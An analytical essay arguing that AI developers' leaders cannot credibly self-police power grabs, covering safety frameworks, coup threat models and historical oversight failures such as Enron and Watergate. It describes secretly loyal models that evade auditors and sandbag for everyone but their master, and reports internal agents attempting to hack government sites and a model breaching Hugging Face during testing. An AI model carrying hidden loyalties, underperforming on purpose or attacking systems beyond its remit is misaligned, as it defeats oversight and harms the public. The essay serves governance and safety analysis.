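# Why AI developers cannot credibly police their own potential power grabs

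## What the leaders of an AI developer control

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Training these models costs so much that only a handful of companies attempt it. In each company, a small group of leaders decides what the models are for and who may use them. This group consists of the chief executive, the founders and the senior staff who can direct training, access and internal use. The same people set the company's safety rules. Outsiders therefore have reason to ask whether those rules would stop a leader who tried to use the company's models to take political power, even if no current executive plans to do so.

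Most of the rules are in a safety framework, a developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A standard example of such a capability is helping to build biological or chemical weapons. Frameworks began as voluntary documents, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) still counted them among the industry's self-governance measures. California and New York law now requires documents of this type, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). But each developer still writes its own framework, and its senior people make the final decisions.

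### Models that only insiders have

AI developers usually use a new model internally before releasing it to the public. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, define this internal deployment as making a system available for use "exclusively for the developing organization". OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it publicly available only in early 2024.

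Commercial incentives may lengthen these gaps. If a model can do the work of AI researchers, its developer might earn more by using it to speed up work on the next model than by selling access to it, and selling access would also let competitors use it. Internal versions can also have weaker safeguards. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones the public version would refuse.

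Access inside the company could extend to all staff, to chosen teams, or to leadership alone. Stix and colleagues raise the possibility that access could be so narrow that the chief executive might have a model even the board cannot use. Companies publish so little about internal access that outsiders cannot tell how common these arrangements are.

### What leadership can direct

Leadership's authority covers most of what someone would need in order to misuse a model:

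- Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, and can retrain it to drop its safeguards.
- Training data and instructions, which shape what a model will do and for whom. The instructions include the system prompt, a text that the model receives ahead of every user's request. In 2025 the system prompt of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, for a time told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.
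- Computing power. Senior figures influence which projects get the chips, including their own.
- Access rights. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), point out that a chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use of a model on grounds of productivity or legal liability. Employees would find it hard to stop this.
- Usage logs, the records of who asked a model for what. They are the obvious evidence of misuse, and the company keeps them.
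- What the public and the state learn. Developers disclose how much of their research AI now does "voluntarily, sporadically, and each according to its own metrics", as Pistillo and colleagues put it. OpenAI published one such account in September 2026. On the same weekend, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports, its chief scientist called for mandatory safety rules.

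Leaders with authority over all this may still be unable to use it in secret, because engineers write and review the training code and some of them would notice something odd. Forethought, a research organisation, judged in April 2025 that slipping a hidden loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult because it took so much technical work. Leaders' ability to act in secret therefore depends heavily on how many people have to cooperate, or at least look away, and on whether that number is falling.

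### What counts as a power grab

A power grab is an attempt by a person or small group to gain control over a state or society outside lawful and accountable processes. Most of what makes AI companies powerful does not meet this definition. A developer that earns enormous profits, wins defence contracts or lobbies heavily gains influence, perhaps too much, but courts, regulators and voters can see it happening and resist it.

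Legality alone is a poor test of misuse. Forethought concedes that some misuse on the way to a coup is continuous with legal activity such as lobbying, and that planting a secret loyalty in a model may not break any existing law. It seems better to ask whether the people affected could find out what someone had done and reverse it. A hidden loyalty in software that a government relies on fails that test even if it is legal.

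Heads of state can also gain power gradually, by removing the checks on it from within the political system. Political scientists call this backsliding, and in extreme cases it ends in a coup by the sitting leader. Stix and colleagues describe a different gradual process, in which governments come to depend on a company's models for critical operations until the company holds power that nobody planned to give it. This is not a power grab, because nobody has tried to seize power, but it would make seizing power much easier for an ambitious executive.

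### Three routes to a takeover

Seizing a state has always required other people's cooperation. Some of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 used only a few battalions, but those battalions had to obey and other forces had to stay out of it. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation, and describe three ways this might happen.

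One is a workforce of AI systems loyal only to the person at the top of an institution. In an army, these would be drones and robots that obey the head of state even when the order is illegal. In a civil service, they would replace officials who can now stall, resign or talk to the press. The paper's example from inside an AI company is the most instructive, because nobody in it starts out intending a coup. The company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management persuades them that these would hurt productivity. If someone later tells the system to plant hidden loyalties in its successor, it will comply, because doing so is unethical but not illegal.

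Leaders could also gain power through secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions, deliberately built into a model, to serve one person's or group's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) names executives at AI companies among the people such a model might serve. In a scenario described by Forethought, a chief executive who has replaced human researchers with obedient AI systems orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, and eventually a military buys the result. The military may test the model carefully and still find nothing, because the loyalty was built in at the developer long before the sale and the model itself could be working to pass the test.

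The remaining route is exclusive access to a model that surpasses the best human experts in decisive capabilities: cyber offence, weapons design, political strategy and persuasion. A small group with such a model could break into automated military systems and turn them on the government. It could also design weapons and build them in robotic factories, with no human workers to raise the alarm, or out-plan every opponent in ordinary politics. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies, if each needed no more computation than a human brain. The route only works if other people lack comparable systems, because groups with similar capabilities could keep one another in check.

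The routes also reinforce each other. An openly obedient AI workforce would be ideal for planting secret loyalties, and a secretly loyal model could underperform for everyone except its master, who would then have exclusive access to its full capabilities.

### An executive behind closed doors

Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers at one company receive unrestricted access to the next model. Limiting access to this group is easy to justify when leaks would help competitors. The group begins to use the model for its own ends, which may be deliberate or may start as a harmless widening of what the model is for. The model writes persuasive material, finds psychological weaknesses to exploit and runs complicated schemes, without the human intermediaries that ordinary corporate abuse needs or the paper trail it leaves. The scenario adds a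 slow and possibly innocent beginning to the account by Davidson and colleagues, but its final steps to a coup are taken from that account and should not count as independent support for it.

Outsiders might miss rapid progress inside an AI company, because governments can notice a new data centre but cannot easily notice better software running on chips the company already has. Stix and colleagues illustrate the speed with a calculation. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that efficiency after *t* years is 3^*t* times its starting value. If an internal model triples that yearly factor, efficiency grows as 9^*t* instead. A year's worth of the old progress then takes half a year, since 9^*t* = 3 when *t* = 1/2.

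In April 2025, the example's doubled rate of progress was hypothetical. Pistillo and colleagues report that in November 2026 the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice their earlier rate, with internal AI systems likely contributing. This is close to the doubling the example assumed, though the two are not strictly comparable because METR measured task performance and the example's calculation concerns algorithmic efficiency.

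### How far the models of late 2026 have come

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three routes needed AI far more advanced than any that existed then. AI has since advanced part of the way to that level, and most of that progress has happened inside the developers.

About 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Pistillo and colleagues collect this and other company figures. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges. It also "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise and approve. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. OpenAI has also met its goal of building an "automated research intern",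 a system that can handle well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. It aims to build a full automated researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

People still choose the research directions and approve the large training runs and releases. Anthropic has not reported Claude working fully autonomously in any part of its AI research that it has measured, and *When AI builds itself* says the company has not built a model that designs its own successor. Even in AI research, where the loyal AI workforce is most advanced, a chief executive could not yet carry on without human researchers.

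AI is further from replacing people outside the developers. Frontier models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support operational targeting, according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues' summary of their own paper. This is a serious foothold, but the models assist soldiers, and a coup by loyal AI systems would require systems that replace them.

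Secret loyalties have become more feasible, at least in simple forms. They differ in how often they operate, from only when a password is given to constantly looking for an opportunity, and in how freely the model acts, from one fixed action to whatever would help its master most. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained narrow loyalties into Qwen-2.5, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Under realistic limits, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to tell them from normal ones. Direct questioning never worked, even when the auditors knew the general form of the loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) treats broad loyalties as the most worrying kind, but whether anyone can build them with current methods is an open question.

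The closest thing to a secret loyalty in a public product was Grok 4, which in July 2025 turned out to be looking up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, because nobody built it in on purpose, but it suggests what one could look like from outside.

Planting a loyalty unnoticed has probably become easier too. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues worry about agents that act against their developer, but such limited human review would also help an executive whose agents were following instructions. A monitor designed to detect disobedience might not flag those agents.

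The strongest evidence about exclusive access concerns hacking, while secret weapons factories remain hypothetical. In 2026, agents used internally at the leading companies caused a series of incidents, including attempts to hack government websites and other firms. No executive is reported to have ordered these, but they show that internal models can attack real targets. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, shows that a single company can choose to direct a large number of agents at one task. Around 10,000 coordinated agents worked on the problem for 88 hours.

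The leaders of an AI developer also lack a large enough lead over their rivals to seize power. The top developers have stayed within months of one another, so no leadership has had decisive capabilities to itself for long. This closeness protects less as progress speeds up, because at double the speed, a three-month lead represents as much progress as a six-month lead did before.

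## The conflict-of-interest argument, step by step

Safety frameworks may work well against terrorists, hackers and reckless customers, because a developer's leaders want to stop those people too. They are much weaker when the person to stop is one of the leaders. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Leaders decide what their company's safety framework covers, when it applies and whether the company has followed it.
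2. The same leaders could misuse the company's models more easily than anyone else.
3. A check gives outsiders little assurance if the person it should restrain can rewrite it, interpret it or switch it off.

If all three premises hold, outsiders have little reason to rely on a developer's own framework to prevent a power grab by its leaders. This is true even if the leaders are trustworthy, because outsiders could not tell that they are. Leaders control model weights, access rights and usage logs, which supports the premise that they have the opportunity to seize power. Most of the dispute is therefore about who makes decisions under the frameworks and how much that matters.

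### Who decides under the frameworks

Final decisions about risk stay inside the company at all three leading developers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a designee makes all of these decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but leadership appoints its members and chair and can decide without the group. A board committee can review the decisions, and the board can reverse them.

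Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust must also approve the decision only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers are creating anyway.

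Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council approve the response to a dangerous capability. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, led that council in 2025.

Leaders also choose which dangers their safety frameworks cover. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a bloodless seizure of power might cause neither. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and now handles it through other policies. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, does include election interference, though OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. That document applies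 mainly to released models and covers internal ones only in some cases, for risks from circumventing oversight. An executive who used an unreleased model to sway an election would therefore probably fall outside it.

Anthropic comes closest to covering its own leaders. Its policy has a threshold for AI that can automate AI research, partly because such AI could upset the global balance of power. It recommends that developers who reach this threshold have controls on internal use that bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour, including by staff. In May 2025, it had loosened one of its security standards, which no longer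 had to withstand attacks by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that they added little to the risks in question.

A rule about dangerous capabilities applies only once somebody decides that a model has them. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. In August, the company concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for hacking. Its framework requires it to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold and announced that it was rewriting the framework.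 In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it.

The pause counts in OpenAI's favour, since a company that ignored its own rules would have carried on. But OpenAI itself judged how dangerous Astra was and which safeguards were good enough to continue, and it began revising its rules as soon as the strictest of them seemed to apply.

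Outsiders are poorly placed to check these judgements. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026, it relied on safeguards to block dangerous hacking requests. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute had found a general way around them in six hours of expert work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* said that nobody outside could tell whether the safeguards were good enough.

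Anthropic also largely judges for itself whether it has followed its rules. Its Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy, settles questions about its meaning and receives reports of breaches. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and disclosed that it had finished some tests three days after a three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal and extended the deadline to six months. The company therefore found the breach, assessed it and changed the rule itself, although the longer interval may well have produced better tests and few companies would have admitted to a three-day delay. Anthropic now commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check whether it followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

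Outsiders can find it hard to establish even basic facts about an AI developer. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Finally, leaders can change the policies themselves. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on a proposed amendment and the chief executive decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in the first seven months of 2026. Some amendments tightened it. In April 2026, for example, the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports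 and to approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic loosened a different safeguard, citing the sensitivity of the material in the reports. It had promised to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises to show them to at least 200 employees.

At both companies, the board is therefore the main formal limit on the chief executive. OpenAI's safety committee is part of the board of its non-profit foundation, and the OpenAI Foundation says the committee's remit covers safety and security practices across the whole company. How well this limit works depends on what directors learn and whether they would act against the chief executive.

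### The pause promise that Anthropic withdrew

The clearest test so far of a developer's promise about its own conduct came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, this meant Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

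The rewritten policy has no such unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still commits to delaying development in some situations, such as when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor. In that case, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But Anthropic decides whether it is ahead, and the commitment ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

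Anthropic presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Its main argument was that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses the ability to do useful safety research. This argument is serious and may be right. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen. It withdrew the promise in advance because it thought keeping it might become a mistake.

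An Anthropic board member wrote that the new approach was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. This worked only because the sailors had orders to ignore him if he asked to be released. Nobody had similar power to refuse if Anthropic wanted to be released from its promise.

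Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything. The second conclusion goes too far, because published promises give employees and journalists something to measure a company against, and Anthropic had to explain itself in public. But the episode does show that a pause promise lasts only as long as the company's leadership and board think it worth keeping. This is a problem even if nobody suspects a power grab, because leaders who can drop a commitment out of honest concern about competitors can also drop it by feigning that concern.

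### Why a promise needs someone else to enforce it

A credible commitment is a promise outsiders have reason to believe because the promiser can't break it or would be harmed by doing so. The economist Thomas Schelling explored the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, a kidnapper would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises to keep quiet, but the kidnapper can't rely on even a sincere promise, because the victim will have every reason to break it once he is free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to give the kidnapper evidence to blackmail him with. Schelling also pointed out that companies benefit from being open to lawsuits, since few people would lend money to a company they could not sue.

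Douglass North and Barry Weingast applied this reasoning to governments in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). England's Stuart kings took loans, sometimes by force, and often repaid them late. They could dismiss judges who ruled against them, so lenders could not rely on the courts. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and could audit spending, and the Crown could no longer remove judges at will. Parliament had also just replaced a king, so its threat to do so again was credible. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697. On this account, the Crown could borrow more because it had lost the power to cheat its lenders. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) later found that Britain's borrowing costs stayed high for decades, which suggests that investors were slow to trust the new arrangements fully.

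English law has a related rule that no one should judge their own case. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a ruling by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, because he owned shares in the canal company he had ruled for. The judges did not believe the shares had influenced him, but they thought the public should not have to take a judge's impartiality on trust.

A safety framework lacks most of what made the English Crown's promises believable. The developer's leaders can amend it, they appoint many of the people who apply it, and no outside body can remove them for breaking it. The law has begun to change this in limited ways. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, and OpenAI has committed to publishing and justifying material changes to its legal framework within 30 days.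 These measures make secret breaches riskier, but a developer can still openly adopt weaker rules, and a fine of that size would not deter anyone who expected to end up controlling the state that imposed it.

### When a power grab pays

A simple calculation shows why control over the checks matters so much. Suppose a successful power grab is worth *G* to a leader, a failed one costs *L*, and the chance of being stopped is *p*. Doing nothing is worth zero. The attempt pays on average if

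(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* > 0, which is the same as *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 100 and *L* = 50, the attempt is worthwhile unless the chance of being stopped is more than two thirds. Harsher punishment lowers that threshold, but slowly. If the loss from failure equals the gain from success, the checks still have to work more than half the time to deter the attempt. If they work only one time in ten, the loss has to be nine times the gain before the attempt stops being worthwhile.

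An AI developer's leaders may control much of their own chance of being caught, which most efforts to deter crime treat as under police control. Suppose success is worth 100 to a chief executive, being stopped is worth −50, and the checks would work 80% of the time. An attempt is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20, and a calculating executive would not make one. If moving the usage logs to a loyal team and restricting access to the model first cuts the chance of being stopped to 50%, the attempt is worth +25. Each of those steps has an ordinary business justification and could come months before anything illegal. A good check therefore has to be hard to weaken in advance, as well as likely to work when an attempt is made.

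The numbers are invented, and real people do not calculate like this. Most executives would find a coup repellent no matter what they stood to gain. But the model also covers a leader who acts out of fear. Suppose the executive believes that a rival will otherwise seize power, and counts that outcome as a loss of 20. Doing nothing now means losing 20, so the attempt is worthwhile unless the chance of being stopped exceeds (100 + 20)/(100 + 50), or 80%. A leader who sincerely believes a rival's victory would be disastrous is therefore harder to deter than one who is merely greedy.

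### How much a promise tells outsiders

Promises might still be useful as evidence of character. To see how useful, suppose 5% of leaders in this position would misuse their power, a figure chosen for illustration. Of 2,000 such leaders, 100 would misuse it and 1,900 would not. All 2,000 are asked to promise publicly that they will never misuse it.

Making the promise requires no sacrifice, so all 1,900 trustworthy leaders make it, and so do 95 of the 100 who would misuse their power. Hearing the promise only slightly lowers the chance outsiders should assign to a leader misusing power, from 5% to about 4.8% (95/1,995).

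Now suppose the leaders are asked to accept a binding check instead, such as an outside body that can see every use of the model and shut it down. All the trustworthy leaders accept, but only 20 of the others do, because the check would ruin their plans. Among those who accept, the untrustworthy share falls to 20/1,920, or about 1%. A leader's acceptance therefore gives outsiders evidence of trustworthiness, even before the check has stopped anyone.

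This second result depends on trustworthy leaders accepting the check, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause promise suggests that many would not. They may fear leaks or losing ground to competitors. If only 60% of trustworthy leaders accept, the untrustworthy share of those who accept rises to about 1.7%, which is still much better than the promise achieves. Among those who refuse, it is about 9.5%. A refusal should therefore make outsiders somewhat more suspicious, although more than nine in ten leaders who refuse would still be trustworthy. Outsiders could learn more from refusals if a law imposed the same check on every developer's competitors, because honest leaders would then have one less reason to resist it.

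### Good faith

The most natural objection is that the people running AI developers have given no sign of wanting to seize power. Some developers have acted against their immediate commercial interests, as OpenAI did when it paused Astra's training. *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

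Even if all of this is true, outsiders cannot inspect a leader's motives, just as the House of Lords could not inspect Lord Cottenham's, and a leader planning a power grab would publish the same statements. Leaders also change, and a framework that relies on the current chief executive's character will pass, along with much more capable models, to a successor whom nobody outside the company chose. A leader acting in good faith might also take control for fear that someone worse would, as in the earlier calculation.

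Honest leaders arguably have the most to gain from binding checks, because the checks let them prove their good faith, which they cannot do with words alone. Checks also slow decisions, expose secrets to more people, and leave developers subject to outsiders' mistakes. Leaders' good faith is a reason to limit these drawbacks, but the checks are still necessary.

### Reputation, investors and rivals

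Market pressure may restrain a company's leaders from breaking promises, even without special oversight, when customers find out about misconduct and the company still needs them afterwards. A power grab might meet neither condition. It would be secret while it was under way, and if it succeeded, the leaders would be running the country and would hardly be affected by losing some customers. Concern for reputation protects better against the long series of small abuses that might come first.

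Investors have more direct power than customers, through their money and sometimes their votes. But *Determining the power of investors over frontier AI labs* argues that the usual mechanisms of investor influence work only on average and over long periods. It cites the cryptocurrency exchange FTX as an example of how investors regularly fail to prevent disastrous decisions in the short term. Investors may also side with the executive, as several of OpenAI's backers did when its board dismissed Altman in 2023. Some investors might not even object to owning part of a company that had become immensely powerful.

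Rivals offer better protection. Altman and Brockman write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", and they are partly right, because a leading developer whose competitors have similar models cannot easily overpower everyone else. But competition also pushes leading developers to remove their own restraints. Anthropic gave it as the reason for dropping its unilateral pause commitment, and OpenAI's framework allows weaker safeguards, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of the protocols could also depend on what other developers did. Rivals can also see only what a company releases, so they know little about what its leaders do with unreleased models.

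### Conflicts of interest in other industries

Leaders of banks, drug companies and airlines could all profit from breaking the rules, and society manages that risk. The research agenda *Corporate governance for frontier AI labs* describes corporate governance as basic to every industry, partly because it subjects decisions to independent challenge and holds decision-makers to account.

These industries are a good guide to what works, and they mostly do not leave enforcement to the people it is meant to restrain. Since 2002, American law has required a committee of independent directors, not the chief executive, to hire and oversee a listed company's auditor, and a separate public body inspects the auditors. Drug companies run their own trials, but a regulator decides whether they may sell the drug. The comparison therefore supports outside checks on AI developers. It would count against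 the argument only if AI developers already had checks of similar strength, but so far they write their own frameworks and make the decisions under them.

Ordinary checks can also fail at first and still work later. A company that has falsified its accounts can correct them, a court can compensate investors, and prosecutors can charge the executives years later. After a successful power grab, however, the courts and prosecutors might answer to the person they should be investigating, so slow checks may be useless.

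### The state's power over developers

A company has no army, and a government that felt threatened could arrest its executives and cut off its electricity. The United States showed some of this power in June 2026. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two models, Fable and Mythos, after Amazon reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and reach its hacking capabilities. The government imposed strict export controls, and Anthropic took the models offline entirely, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

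That is strong evidence that a developer could not openly defy a state, but it is weaker evidence against a hidden power grab. Officials acted because another company found the problem and told them, and no outside company can report on a model that only a few insiders can use. The state's strength could even add to the danger, since power grabs through loyal AI workforces and secret loyalties both rely on armies and ministries using the developer's models. Just Security argues that the US government already depends on a company it is openly in conflict with. If a government in that position used its soldiers against the company, it could lose systems it needs.

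The June order also illustrates the opposite worry, that state control could be worse. Axios notes that governments could make such decisions secretly and with little public approval. Governments already have police, prisons and armies, and a head of state might want a developer's models for his own power grab. Putting the state in charge of frontier AI could therefore shift the conflict of interest to someone more dangerous.

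This is a good objection to nationalisation and to any check that a single official controls, but it does little to justify letting companies police themselves, because there are many arrangements between the two. For example, courts can review a regulator's orders, and outside inspectors can see a company's records without having any authority over how it uses its models. The argument about developers also applies to governments. The public has little reason to rely on people to restrain a president who can appoint, instruct and dismiss them.

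### Five questions for any check

The argument would be of limited use if it only recommended distrust. It can also help to compare the checks that people have proposed, by asking what each would do if a developer's leaders tried to misuse its models. The test has five questions:

- **Does the check learn of misuse?** A board that sees only the reports management prepares may never hear about a secret project.
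- **Is it independent of leadership?** This includes who appoints, pays and can dismiss the people involved, and who can rewrite their powers.
- **Can it stop the act?** Publishing criticism, resigning and giving advice may all help, but none of them takes a model away from anyone.
- **Is it fast enough?** A quarterly meeting is too slow for a plan that takes weeks.
- **Will it be obeyed?** An order to shut down a model has no effect if the engineers, or the AI systems that have replaced them, follow the chief executive instead.

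OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does well on the first question for models it reviews before release, but badly on the next two, because leadership appoints its members and can decide without them. Outsiders should therefore give the group little weight as protection against the chief executive, though this is no criticism of the group, which exists to advise on product risks.

A check usually needs a good answer to all five questions. If it has a 90% chance of passing each one, given that it has passed those before it, its chance of working is 0.9^5, or about 59%. That is below the two thirds needed to make a power grab not worth attempting in the earlier example, even though each part of the check looks reliable. Adding a second check of the same quality raises the chance that at least one works to about 83%, but only if the two fail independently. If the same leader can disable both, for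 instance by withholding the same logs, the second check may add almost nothing.

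## How executives and rulers have defeated internal checks

Long before frontier AI, company executives and heads of state found ways around the boards, auditors, prosecutors and parliaments meant to restrain them. They usually left these checks in place but chose their members and controlled what those members knew, dismissed overseers who caused trouble, or finished acting before anyone could stop them.

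### Controlling who oversees and what they learn

Enron, a Texas energy company, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. It had a code of ethics, an experienced board and a leading accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, as its auditor. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, wanted to run private investment funds that would do business with Enron, which meant negotiating against his own employer. The code prohibited this but let the chief executive, Kenneth Lay, waive the rule if he judged that the company would not suffer. Lay waived it for Fastow, and the board ratified waivers for three funds in 1999 and 2000.

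The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) describes how easily Fastow got the board to approve his funds. The board approved the first in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. Fastow was so confident the second would be approved that its marketing document was ready to go out the day after the vote. The document disclosed that two of his subordinates, neither of whom had a waiver, were also running the fund, but one director who received a copy in the post threw it away unread. The funds later made hundreds of millions of dollars at Enron's expense.

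An employee of Andersen, Enron's auditor, wrote in May 1999 that the plan involved "conflicts galore" and asked why any director would approve it. David Duncan, who led Andersen's work for Enron, agreed that it was a bad idea but said Andersen would not accept it without the board's approval. The board approved the plan. When senators later questioned them, the directors pointed out that Andersen had approved Enron's accounts every year. The auditor and the board had each relied on the other, so Enron had fewer independent checks than it seemed to have.

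Andersen also had a lot to lose by objecting. Enron paid it about $52 million in 2000, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Andersen's consultants had helped design some of the transactions that its auditors then examined. In March 2001, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from overseeing the Enron account at Enron's request. Enron's directors said they never heard about this. None of the audit committee members whom Senate investigators interviewed had ever telephoned Andersen.

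In August 2001, Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president, wrote to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that she feared the company would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She advised him not to use Enron's usual law firm, Vinson & Elkins, to investigate, because it had worked on some of the deals. Lay used it anyway, and the firm agreed not to second-guess the accounting of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. In October, the firm advised that Enron did not need a wider investigation. The directors told the Senate that neither management nor the law firm had told them what Watkins alleged about the most dangerous deals. Enron filed for bankruptcy less than four months after she wrote.

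The subcommittee did not accept the directors' ignorance as an excuse, because they had seen more than a dozen warning signs and asked few questions. Some directors had financial reasons not to press management. Enron paid one of them $493,914 for consulting in 2000, on top of his pay as a director, and donated to institutions that employed others on the board. Enron's executives therefore got their way partly by controlling information and partly because the directors were comfortable not questioning them.

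Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos in 2003, went further and made her board powerless. *Bad Blood* (2018), by the journalist John Carreyrou, describes how the board decided to replace her as chief executive in 2008, after two senior employees warned a director that her revenue forecasts were unrealistic. She talked the directors out of it in a single meeting and soon fired both employees. She later arranged for each of her shares to carry 100 votes, which gave her more than 99% of the total. George Shultz, a former US secretary of state who sat on the board, testified that the directors never voted on anything because it would have been pointless.

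Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, also influenced what regulators could find out. According to Carreyrou, a state inspector who visited in 2013 saw a laboratory of ordinary commercial machines but not the one downstairs that held Theranos's own unreliable devices. American law requires such laboratories to have a qualified director. When Theranos's director resigned in 2014, Balwani met this requirement on paper by giving the job to his own dermatologist, who later testified that he had spent five to ten hours on it over several months.

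Former employees eventually went to regulators and to Carreyrou, whose first article appeared in *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2015. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022. Her board was formally responsible for overseeing her throughout, but it never seriously threatened her position after 2008.

### Dismissing the overseer

An overseer may be easy to remove even if information can't be withheld from them. In May 1973, Elliot Richardson, President Richard Nixon's nominee for attorney general, promised the Senate that he would appoint an independent prosecutor to investigate the Watergate break-in and its cover-up. He chose Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor. A Justice Department regulation let the attorney general dismiss Cox only for "extraordinary improprieties".

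Cox demanded recordings of Nixon's conversations, and an appeals court ruled in his favour. Nixon offered written summaries instead, but Cox refused them. On Saturday 20 October, Nixon ordered Richardson to dismiss Cox. Richardson refused and resigned, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. The next in line, Robert Bork, believed the president was entitled to give the order and carried it out. FBI agents sealed the prosecutor's offices that night, and the press called these events the Saturday Night Massacre.

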